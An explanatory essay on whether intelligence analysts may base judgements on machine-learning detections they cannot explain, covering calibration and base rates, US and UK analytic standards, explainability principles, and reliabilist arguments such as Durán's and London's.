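# Whether intelligence analysts may act on machine detections they cannot explain

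## What analytic standards ask for, and what a machine detection is

Intelligence agencies use machine-learning models to search satellite images, intercepted signals and large bodies of text for what their analysts are looking for. A machine detection is a model's output marking an item, such as an image, signal, person or message, as being or containing something of interest. Many detections are unexplained, meaning the analyst who receives one cannot say what in the data led the model to flag the item.

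People who work on the problem disagree about what analysts may do with a machine detection they cannot explain. Some hold that nobody should base a judgement on one. Others would accept a good enough record of tested accuracy in place of an explanation, and a third group would let the answer depend on how the agency means to use the detection and how much harm a mistake would do. Most of the public record concerns American and British agencies, which have published the standards their analysis must meet.

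### What a score of 0.93 means

Suppose a model scans a satellite image of a forest road, draws a box round one vehicle and labels it a missile launcher with a score of 0.93. The analyst sees a long dark shape, half under the trees, that could be a launcher or a timber lorry. The screen shows the box and the score, but not which features of the image produced them.

The model is usually a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its builders trained it on images that people had labelled, using an automatic procedure that adjusted the weights until the outputs matched the labels. For each object, the network computes a number for every category it covers, such as launcher, lorry and tank, then converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. In many designs, the scores across the categories must add up to 1.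 In these designs, a high score for "launcher" means that the object fitted the network's pattern for launchers better than its pattern for anything else on the list. If the list has no cranes, a mobile crane will still get scores that add up to 1, and its score for "launcher" may be high.

The software flags an object when its score reaches a threshold that someone has set. With the threshold at 0.8, it passes on every object that scores 0.8 or more and drops the rest, usually without anyone looking at them. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 lets through more real launchers but also more lorries. At 0.95, the vehicle on the forest road would never have reached the analyst. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a launcher, and that person may work in a different office or company from the analyst.

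A score of 0.93 can be read as a 93% chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 93 in 100 of the objects it scores at about 0.93 turn out to be launchers. Training does not guarantee this, since a network's scores can keep rising towards 1 after its labels have stopped getting more accurate. Developers can correct the scores afterwards against images whose contents they know, but the correction holds only for similar images. If half the vehicles in the correction set were launchers, and launchers are very rare on the forest road, then a vehicle scoring 0.93 there is much more likely to be a lorry than the corrected score suggests. Snow on the ground or a new satellite camera can also make the correction inaccurate.

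To test a model, testers run it on images for which they have ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what was there, such as a roadside photograph or a later inspection. They then count the model's hits, misses and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real launchers that the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of everything else, such as lorries, barns and odd shadows, that it flags. These measured rates make up the model's tested record.

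An analyst looking at a flagged vehicle needs to know the model's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are real launchers. Precision depends on the base rate (the share of all examined items that are launchers) as well as on the model. If launchers are rare enough, even a model with high sensitivity and a low false alarm rate will produce mostly wrong flags, because the small fraction of lorries it flags by mistake will outnumber the launchers it detects. If a supplier quotes only sensitivity, or a single figure for "accuracy", the analyst cannot tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

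### Opaque to whom

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sometimes it is opaque only to its user. For example, an older program might flag any vehicle whose length and radar reflection fall within set limits. Its programmers could explain exactly why it flagged a shape on the road, but the analyst may be unable to find out because the supplier treats the limits as a trade secret or the agency has classified them above the analyst's clearance. Giving the analyst access to the limits would end the opacity.

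Even the builders of a large neural network, who can inspect every weight and retrace every multiplication, may be unable to explain in terms of axles and missile tubes why a particular vehicle scored 0.93. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most affected a score, though researchers dispute how much they help. If only the user lacks an explanation, someone else can check the reasoning and vouch for the detection, but if nobody has one, people can vouch only for how they built the model and how it has performed.

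### From collection to finished intelligence

A satellite photographing the forest road is collection, the gathering of raw material. Processing makes that material usable, which for imagery means correcting and aligning the picture and, increasingly, running detection models over it. The result is a lead. An imagery analyst may follow it up and write a report based on that one kind of source. An all-source analyst then weighs the report together with intercepts, accounts from human agents and public information, and reaches an assessment. The assessment becomes finished intelligence once the agency issues it to decision-makers.

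"Acting on" the detection can mean several things. The analyst may just look at the image again, in which case a false flag wastes a minute. The analyst may also ask for another satellite pass over the road, which stops the satellite from photographing something else. Using a detection only to direct a person or another sensor to look is called cueing. The analyst goes further by reporting to colleagues that a launcher was on the road, because they may never see the image or the score. An assessment might then use the sighting to support a sentence such as "the brigade has moved its missiles forward", which a minister may read without learning that a model was involved. A commander may also pick the vehicle as a target, and a mistake can't be corrected after a strike.

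Analytic standards govern written analysis, which does not include a request for a second look. An analyst can therefore follow up on a detection without accounting for it under those standards, but must account for it once it enters a product that other people will read.

### Intelligence Community Directive 203

The American standards came out of two failures: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a flawed prewar estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which relied in part on human sources who proved unreliable. In response, the U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which created a Director of National Intelligence over the various agencies and included sections on analytic integrity and objectivity. Thomas Fingar, the first deputy director for analysis, was responsible for carrying out the provisions on analysis. He wrote in *From Mandate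 to Results* (2024) that the law set goals without a plan for reaching them, and that most of the tradecraft it demanded repackaged what good analysts already did. He also thought the law was unfair to most analysts because it blamed them for the faults of a few. His office set up common training for new analysts and began grading the agencies' products against shared standards.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued those standards as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, in June 2007. The version in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under it, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards. In shortened form, an analytic product should:

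1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methodologies;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements;
3. keep intelligence information apart from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. be relevant to its customers and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements have changed, or that they have not;
8. make accurate judgements;
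9. use visual information where that helps.

The first standard is that a product "Properly describes quality and credibility of underlying sources, data, and methodologies". The factors ODNI says analysts may need to describe include a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, the chance that an adversary is practising denial and deception (hiding real activity or displaying false activity), validation, and the technical side of collection. The directive does not mention machine learning or require an analyst to explain how a method arrived at a particular result, but "methodologies" is broad enough to cover a detection model. On a plain reading, an analyst who relies on the launcher detection has to tell the reader that a model made it and how trustworthy the model is. The model's record in testing would do much to meet that duty.

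Other standards are harder to meet with a record alone. The sixth requires analysts to support their judgements with "relevant intelligence information and coherent reasoning", and "the model flagged it" is thin reasoning unless the analyst can explain why the model should be trusted in this instance. The fourth calls for plausible alternatives, which here would include a lorry and a decoy. An analyst who does not know whether the model responded to the vehicle's length or to something on its roof will struggle to say which alternatives the detection makes less likely.

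The third standard, which requires products to distinguish intelligence information from judgements, is awkward to apply to a machine detection. ODNI defines judgements as conclusions drawn from intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. By that definition the picture of the road is information, but the label "missile launcher, 0.93" looks much more like a judgement, although no analyst made it. A product that reports the label as though the satellite had recorded it blurs the distinction between the two.

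Under the eighth standard, by contrast, analysts should use the information they have and should not avoid difficult judgements merely to lower the risk of being wrong. An analyst who discards every unexplained detection, even those from a model that has performed well for years, could fall short of that standard.

### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 also requires analysts who express a likelihood to use a scale of seven bands, each with two permitted terms. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the country's intelligence assessment bodies, publishes a similar "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

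| American terms (ODNI) | Range | British terms (PHIA) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
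| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

Translating a model's score of 0.93 into a standard term for probability would be a mistake unless someone had shown that vehicles scoring 0.93, in places like this one, are launchers about 93% of the time. An American analyst could look up the number and write "very likely"; on the British yardstick it falls into a gap between two bands. PHIA prefers words to figures because most judgements have no quantitative data behind them, and figures would make them look more exact than they are. A detection score given to two decimal places already has that false precision.

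Analysts may not keep strictly to the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. Most said just "likely" or "unlikely". This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that "very likely" in a finished product may be less precise than the table implies. The former analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four broad ones.

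Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence reflects what PHIA calls "the soundness and stability of the foundations" beneath that estimate. British analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. American analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement and on their own understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

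A properly written judgement about the vehicle on the road might read: "The vehicle is very likely a missile launcher. We have low confidence in this assessment, because it rests on one detection by a model that few people have tested on forested terrain." The analyst would need to support the first sentence with the model's precision in such terrain and whatever else they know about the area. The second sentence depends on things the score does not measure, such as the number of cases in the test, how closely they resembled this one, and whether any other source supports the same conclusion. An analyst who cannot explain the detection could still write both sentences, but much of the disagreement is about whether they could ever express high confidence.

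### The British standards

The eight Common Analytical Standards that PHIA (2025) published on 24 March 2025 are much shorter than the American ICD 203 but share much of its content, including the separation of information from assumption and the attention to possible denial and deception. Assessments should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. The standard on auditing differs from ICD 203. Analysts should keep a fully referenced version of each product, with the main evidence for every judgement in its notes, and should record any methods they used, but they "may" mention those methods in the product. A British reader could therefore receive a judgement that relied on a model without being told, provided the file records it, although PHIA also expects analysts to tell readers which sources matter most to the key judgements.

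### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The nine American standards seem not to have changed in either year. In July 2026, FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list, still dated ICD 203 to January 2015 and showed no later revision. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, also still included it that month, under a notice that the community's policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". Technical amendments made before 2025 covered annual training and the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints. Congress amended the law behind that training in December 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*. The version described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342* (2025) added instruction on avoiding political bias. In June 2026, PHIA's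 page on the British yardstick listed no update since its publication in March 2025.

New rules on AI have gone into separate documents. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed a standard in December 2024 on citing public and commercial information, which covers AI-powered services. ODNI's directive on AI itself, ICD 505, followed in January 2025. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that this is not enough, because the tradecraft standards suit a world of scarce secrets and long written reports. It proposes that the standards also cover the data fed into AI tools, the prompts analysts write and their reasons for choosing one model over another. The piece also warns that highly polished visuals can convey more certainty than the underlying intelligence supports. This concern applies reasonably well to a machine detection shown as a neat box with 0.93 printed beside it.

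Congress may instead write the present wording into law. Section 603 of the intelligence authorisation bill for 2027 would codify ICD 203, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026), which recommended in August 2026 that the bill pass. The bill keeps the phrase "sources, data, and methodologies" and changes the directive's "should" to "shall". It leaves out the directive's list of factors, such as deception and validation, and refers analysts to whatever sourcing guidance the Director of National Intelligence prescribes. Agency heads could add to the standards but not contradict them.

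The bill is narrower than the directive in one respect, because it covers only products that draw on more than one type of intelligence. An imagery report based only on the launcher detection would fall outside it. Most products it covers would need a section explaining their tradecraft, including sourcing and uncertainty, but the bill exempts from this requirement products under 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief. A short alert that paired the detection with a single intercept would have to meet the standards but would not have to explain how it did.

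## The view that analysts must be able to explain a detection

The strictest view is that analysts should not base a judgement on a machine detection unless they can explain how the model reached it. McMahon (2024), a senior American intelligence analyst, makes this case in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a report he wrote during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. He argues that analysts who use an AI tool must be able to "understand and explain how results were achieved", and that without this ability they are unlikely to trust the tool or use it successfully.

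McMahon asked what a generative tool, which composes text in answer to a prompt, would have to do for its user to meet two of the nine standards in ICD 203, separating information from judgement and analysing alternatives. In his example, a surveillance team has followed a suspected spy by car. A tool that summarises the team's report as "the subject drove evasively" presents a judgement as a fact. To check that judgement, the analyst needs to know that the subject ran red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside, and needs a cited source for the claim that such driving suggests counter-surveillance.

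A detection model usually supplies only a label, such as "missile launcher", without the observations that would support it. McMahon also mentions facial recognition, a form of detection whose mistaken matches have already led police to arrest the wrong people.

### The four NIST principles

For a definition of a good explanation, McMahon turns to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's principles:

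- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation Accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge Limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

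Suppose the software labels a vehicle as a launcher and highlights its wheels as the reason. An analyst would easily understand this explanation, but it would be inaccurate if the model had responded to tyre tracks in the mud instead. The label could still be correct, because the accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. In 2021, researchers had standard measures of accuracy for decisions but were still developing them for explanations. A chatbot raises the same problem, since it can give a fluent, understandable reason for an answer that it reached in some other way.

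The principles support McMahon less than he suggests. Phillips and colleagues accept that "not all AI systems may require explanations", and offer the principles for systems that are meant or required to be explainable. The principles describe a good explanation but do not settle whether an analyst needs one. Their definition of an explanation is also deliberately broad, and may cover the system's process, including its documentation and information about the data its developers used. A supplier could therefore meet the Explanation principle by describing the training images, without saying why the model flagged this vehicle.

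### What the analyst needs an explanation for

An analyst has to weigh a detection against other evidence. Suppose an intercept mentions a timber convoy due on the forest road that morning. If the model responded to the vehicle's length, a timber lorry would explain the detection about as well as a launcher would. If it responded to a missile canister, the detection conflicts with the intercept, and the analyst must decide which to believe. To know which situation applies, the analyst needs an explanation of this particular detection.

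Detailed error rates could serve some of the same purpose as an explanation. If testers found that the model flags 90 in 100 launchers and 2 in 100 timber lorries, a flag multiplies the odds of a launcher against a lorry by 45, whatever feature triggered it. An analyst who considered only those two possibilities, and thought a lorry 100 times as likely before the flag, would then put the chance of a launcher at about 31%. But the calculation works only if testers counted errors on timber lorries separately, and if those lorries were as hard to see as one that is half under the trees.

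Analysts also need to notice when a model is working outside its range. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird. Analysts need to know a model's limits to anticipate such cases, but they can learn those limits without an explanation of any single detection.

Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that agencies cannot treat AI outputs as black boxes, "regardless of their apparent sophistication or accuracy". It says intelligence professionals must understand a model's training data, biases, confidence levels and failure modes. Good documentation and testing could supply most of these general facts about the model. The article also says agencies should understand how AI systems make decisions, which is harder, and it acknowledges that companies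 will want to protect their algorithms. Even a careful list of a model's limits will have gaps, and an accurate explanation of one detection might reveal a fault that nobody had listed, such as that the model had responded to the trees.

McMahon warns that decision-makers can lose confidence in intelligence if they do not understand the AI tools behind it. A minister who reads about the launcher might ask how often the model is wrong, which the analyst can answer from the model's test results. The minister might also ask how the analyst knows that the vehicle isn't a lorry, and a good answer has to be about that particular vehicle.

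It is unclear how many policymakers would ask for an explanation. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) reports a discussion at the University of Virginia in which Rebecca Hersman, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubted that many policymakers understand or care about tradecraft. She said leaders frustrated by opaque sources and methods may turn to their own chatbots for advice. Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame, told the same panel that AI's ability to explain its reasoning is crucial to confidence in its conclusions, but that neither government nor industry yet has AI that can do this. If she is right, a strict rule that analysts must be able to explain detections would for now keep most neural-network detections out of finished intelligence.

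The last reason is that analysts are accountable for what they write. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive known as ICD 505, holds personnel responsible for analysis they derive from AI and requires them to be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings when appropriate. Analysts have little to review if they have only a label and a score.

The analyst may only need to justify the conclusion, not explain how the model reached it. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) separates motivating reasons, which lead someone to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it. It concludes that people can trust a model whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody can explain them. If the analyst looked at the image again and made out eight wheels and a canister, those would be good reasons to report a launcher, even if the model had responded to the tyre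 tracks. An analyst who could see only a long dark shape would have no such reasons.

### What counts as an explanation for an analyst

A University of Birmingham team studied this question for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* defines explanation as the process by which people establish and maintain common ground with each other or with machines. This requires agreement on which features of a situation deserve attention and why they are relevant.

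The team describes three levels of relevance. At the "cluster" level, certain features typically occur together, such as a long body, a row of heavy wheels and a cylinder on top. The "belief" level gives the reason, which is that a vehicle needs all of them to carry and fire a large missile. The "policy" level justifies the belief and relates it to action, such as sending another satellite over the road. Software that highlights part of an image provides the cluster at most, so the analyst has to supply the rest from knowledge of missile units.

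Under the team's guidelines, an explanation should include relevant causes and features, suit the audience, involve the recipient and, where necessary, help that person act. Chris Baber, whose team did the work, writes in CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* that an explanation is "a conversation about how different answers reflect different preferences and different outcomes", which he contrasts with an account of how the system produced its answer. By his standard, a complete trace of the network's calculations would explain very little to an analyst, but a tool that could answer "would the score fall if the cylinder were missing?" might explain a good deal.

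Baber's position is less strict than McMahon's because it allows a person to accept some advice on the system's confidence alone. His team modelled how people use information in decisions and proposed that a person with no other sources should accept an AI system's recommendation only when its confidence exceeds 94%. The launcher detection, with a confidence of 0.93, would fall just short of this threshold. The threshold means little if the system's confidence is poorly calibrated, and there is no obvious reason why it should be the same for missile launchers as for other tasks.

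*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) questions whether existing explanation tools provide reasons at all. Giving reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the paper argues that black-box models do not meet this condition. It recommends treating the tools' output as information about what caused the model's output. An analyst who takes a highlighted wheel to be the model's reason for a detection may expect too much of the tool and rely on it too heavily. More modest kinds of openness may still be useful. In an initial study of ten intelligence analysts, Hepenstal found that seeing more of how a system worked helped them reason about the data.

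### Why accuracy may not be enough

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that an accurate AI system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually stands between the system and the final decision. He is responding to some philosophers' argument that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation, and part of his response grants their premise that a procedure should be judged on its outcomes.

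He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), who asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants without AI advice were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by a system that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua (2022) observed the opposite failing among 181 professional recruiters, who did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, and put in less effort with the better system. An imagery analyst could likewise dismiss correct launcher detections or accept false ones.

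These experiments show that accuracy is not enough, but they do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation tools have made little or no difference to performance. He thinks this is because the tools do not give users a real understanding of the system, and that better explanations would.

His other argument from outcomes is that explanations help people correct mistakes. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. The moon's shape and colour made that mistake easy to diagnose, but many mistakes are subtler. If an agency learns that a launcher its model detected was really a lorry, but cannot find out what misled the model, it may not know which of its other reports to withdraw. Explanations might also help developers repair the model, although Buijsman concedes that this may be partly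 wishful thinking, since developers have few ways to change a network besides retraining it.

The procedural arguments he collects would apply even if an opaque system produced equally good outcomes. People need explanations to argue for their own interests, plan their lives and contest decisions that affect them. Explanations also check the power that others exercise through AI, which matters for democratic legitimacy. These arguments have force when an agency puts someone on a watchlist because a model flagged their messages, although secrecy may prevent the agency from explaining why. They have almost no force when a model detects a foreign missile brigade.

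One objection is that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. Peters (2024) notes in *Living with Uncertainty* that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, but that others can still have rational grounds for trusting those scientists. Buijsman answers this kind of objection by arguing that a person's explanation, even if imperfect, gives others something to judge. An imagery analyst who cites eight wheels and a canister may be mistaken about what prompted the identification, but a colleague can check the image for those features.

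Buijsman argues that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that they can often do so when an opaque system only supports it. He does not call for a ban on opaque systems, even where the stakes are high. One of his examples is a tool that suggests hypotheses and further tests to doctors who suspect sepsis, without predicting whether the patient has it. The doctors can explain their diagnosis from the test results alone. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined each case independently, and a flag from either led to further tests.

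In intelligence, a model could direct an analyst to a stretch of road, where the analyst would identify the launcher from the image. Buijsman objects mainly to systems whose output has much the same content as the final decision. The label "missile launcher" becomes such an output when the analyst cannot identify the vehicle by eye and copies the label into a report.

He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, its outcomes give no reason to avoid using it. He does not claim that a belief needs an explanation to be justified. His paper therefore gives reasons to restrict how analysts use the launcher detection, but it does not show that the detection is poor evidence of a launcher.

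### Whether ICD 203 demands an explanation

McMahon argues that analysts are unlikely to meet the existing standards with a tool whose findings they cannot trace and replicate. The first argument against reading an explanation requirement into ICD 203 rests on the directive's first standard, which covers describing sources and methodologies. ODNI lists accuracy and validation among the factors there, and an analyst who reported how the model had performed in tests on forest roads would be describing both.

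ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), says that sourcing information should help readers assess the quality and scope of the sources. Error rates arguably do this better than a highlighted picture. McMahon himself suggests that analysts could address the first standard with a caveat about an AI tool's role, which would be much less than an explanation. He adds that analysts may not know whether a tool played any role. ICD 505 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless operational or security considerations prevent it.

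Supporters of this view reply that an error record describes the model's performance on other images. To apply it to this vehicle, the analyst has to assume that the forest road resembles the places where testers tried the model. ODNI says that products should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument and explain what follows if it is wrong, but an error record alone includes neither the assumption nor that explanation.

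An analyst could meet that objection without explaining the detection. The analyst might argue that nine in ten of the model's flags on roads like this one are correct, that nothing else known about the area makes a launcher less likely, and that the vehicle is therefore probably a launcher. This is coherent reasoning, which ICD 203 also requires, and its weakest point is the assumption that the model's record on similar roads applies to this one. Explaining the detection would help defend that assumption, but so would testing the model on nearby roads, and ICD 203 does not give either priority. Under the directive's wording, stating the error record appears to be enough if the analyst also shows why it applies.

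Other American rules give the strict view more support. Defense One's *New Intelligence-Community AI Principles Seek to Make Tools Useful — and Law-Abiding* (2020) reported that ODNI's principles call on agencies to use "explainable and understandable methods". ICD 505 makes following the community's guidance on AI ethics a minimum safeguard, but it does so in a passage about civil liberties and privacy. An agency could also argue that a method is explainable if its developers can describe how they built and tested it, even if they cannot explain each detection. The rules may change again, since Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that ODNI was developing a policy framework in March 2026 to speed up AI adoption.

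McMahon wants to amend ICD 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately limited the amendment to analysts' assessments and judgements, excluding the large volume of data that agencies may process with other machine-learning methods. A model that searches satellite images for launchers uses one of those methods, so the amendment would not require anyone to explain its detections.

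## The view that a tested record of accuracy is enough

Even if no rule requires analysts to explain a detection, they need some reason to believe it. Some philosophers think a model's tested record of accuracy can be reason enough. Their argument starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say why.

### Reliabilism

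Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that this difference in reliability makes a belief justified or unjustified. Justification therefore comes in degrees. Someone who glimpses a mountain goat far away has less justification for believing it is a goat than someone who gets a good look from 30 yards, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. The process that produces a belief need not be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman did not specify how reliable the process must be, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague on that point.

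Goldman argued that a person can have a justified belief without being able to state the justification, which philosophers had often assumed was impossible. His example was a person who learned something from compelling evidence and has since forgotten the evidence. This person may be unable to defend the belief, but Goldman held that it is still justified. Epistemologists came to regard his paper as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*.

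The theory does not transfer directly to machine detections. Goldman counted only processes inside the believer's nervous system, so his theory covers the analyst's step from the flag to the belief but not the launcher model itself. If the analyst concludes that a flagged vehicle is probably a launcher because most of the model's flags are correct, the theory requires that the belief about the model's flags be justified too. Goldman also thought that someone who believes whatever the Pope asserts would not be justified in those beliefs, even if the Pope were infallible. He tentatively suggested that a process should count only if it can operate on any subject matter. Believing whatever one launcher model flags looks uncomfortably similar to the Pope example.

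It can also be hard to decide which process to assess. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) discusses this difficulty as the generality problem. The flag on the forest road belongs to the set of all the model's detections, to its launcher detections, and to its detections of half-hidden vehicles among trees, and each group may have a different error rate. Goldman acknowledged that a narrow enough description fits only one case, which makes the process either completely reliable or completely unreliable. For an analyst, this matters in practice because somebody has to decide which test results apply to the vehicle.

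### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has adapted the theory to computers. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) began with simulations, which take more steps than anyone could follow and check. They argued that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the program against its mathematics and the real world, from agreement between differently built models, from the techniques' past successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. They considered expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself, but accepted that climate scientists have to rely on it because they have little data for testing.

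In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended this account to machine learning. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. To count as reliable, an algorithm must give true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Its makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators", his term for methods and practices that give people grounds for trusting it.

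He divides these indicators into three types. Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, how the developers handled their data, and whether the algorithm works on unfamiliar cases. Computer-based scientific practice concerns the knowledge behind the algorithm, such as whether people who understand missile units helped define what counts as a launcher. In the social construction of reliability, a wider community debates the results, repeats the tests, and accepts or rejects the outputs.

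A tested record belongs to the first type, and Durán does not think it is enough. He writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases. A model tested only on easy images might have an excellent record without having that tendency. He cites a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care patients received, while doctors assumed it compared patients who received the same care. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of the prediction could have removed the care that made it accurate.

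A model may also be reliable only in some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. A model that detects launchers well in desert might similarly fail in forest. Durán does not say how much weight each indicator deserves or what to do when they conflict, so an agency can use his account to decide what to ask about a model, but not to judge whether the answers are good enough.

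### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main example of impressive accuracy that justifies nothing is a neural network that sorted men's faces into criminals and non-criminals. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) defends the experiment and reproduces the original paper. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. Police sources supplied the 730 labelled as criminals, 330 of whom were wanted suspects, and a program gathered the other 1,126 from the internet. Wu and Zhang cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck, then repeatedly trained the network on nine-tenths of them and tested it on the rest.

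The network labelled 89.51% of the faces correctly. Labelling every face non-criminal would have been correct for about 61%. Wu and Zhang also reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.9540. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases. If someone picked one photograph at random from each group, the network would give the criminal's photograph the higher score about 95% of the time. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but AUC does not depend on the threshold or on how common criminals are, so a user cannot work out from it how many flags will be wrong.

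Wu and Zhang worked that out separately. They put the network's sensitivity at 89% and its false alarm rate at 7%. Among their own photographs, these rates would make about 89% of the flags correct. In the general population, using a crime rate of 0.36%, the share of correct flags falls to 4.39%:

0.89 × 0.0036 ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.0439

They gave this as one reason for opposing any practical use of their method.

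The 89.51% accuracy probably had little to do with crime. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that the two groups of photographs came from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the labels perfectly. If all the criminals wore black hats and everyone else wore white ones, a network could score 100% by learning to recognise hats. Testing it on photographs held back from training would not expose the fault, because the hats would match the labels in those photographs too.

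Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out such explanations. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the network was not overfitting (learning quirks of a small sample). But random labels also break the link between label and source, so accuracy would fall even if the network relied on the source. They then added visible noise to the photographs to hide the traces of particular cameras, and the network still scored 76.88%. That noise would not hide a facial expression or the look of a professional portrait. The criminals' photographs were government-issued, while organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. Wu and Zhang accepted that they had not controlled for social and economic status, and that treating court convictions as ground truth was "a serious oversight".

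Durán's own objection would stand even if all the photographs had come from one source. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network had no connection with any research on the subject, so he thinks no level of accuracy could justify calling someone a criminal from a photograph. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one person, taken before they think of a crime, while they are planning it, after they commit it, during the sentence and after release. There is no sensible way to choose which to label "criminal". A missile launcher, however, is a physical object, and an inspector on the forest road could settle whether one was there. The objection is therefore much weaker against a model that detects launchers than against one that flags "suspicious" messages or people.

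Durán also uses the example to argue, less convincingly, that transparency does not help. Wu and Zhang found that the features separating the two groups included the curve of the upper lip and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth. A smile changes both, and some critics suspected that the network was just detecting smiles. In a footnote, Durán allows that an explanation tool could in principle show that an algorithm was ignoring the relevant parts of a picture. Still, nobody needed an explanation of the network to find the basic fault, because Wu and Zhang reported where the photographs came from.

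### The argument from medicine

The best-known practical case for putting accuracy before explanation is *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, a 2019 article by Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argued that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful evidence that a treatment works is a better guide than a plausible account of why it should. He drew the same conclusion about opaque diagnostic systems, but wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks it had been validated for.

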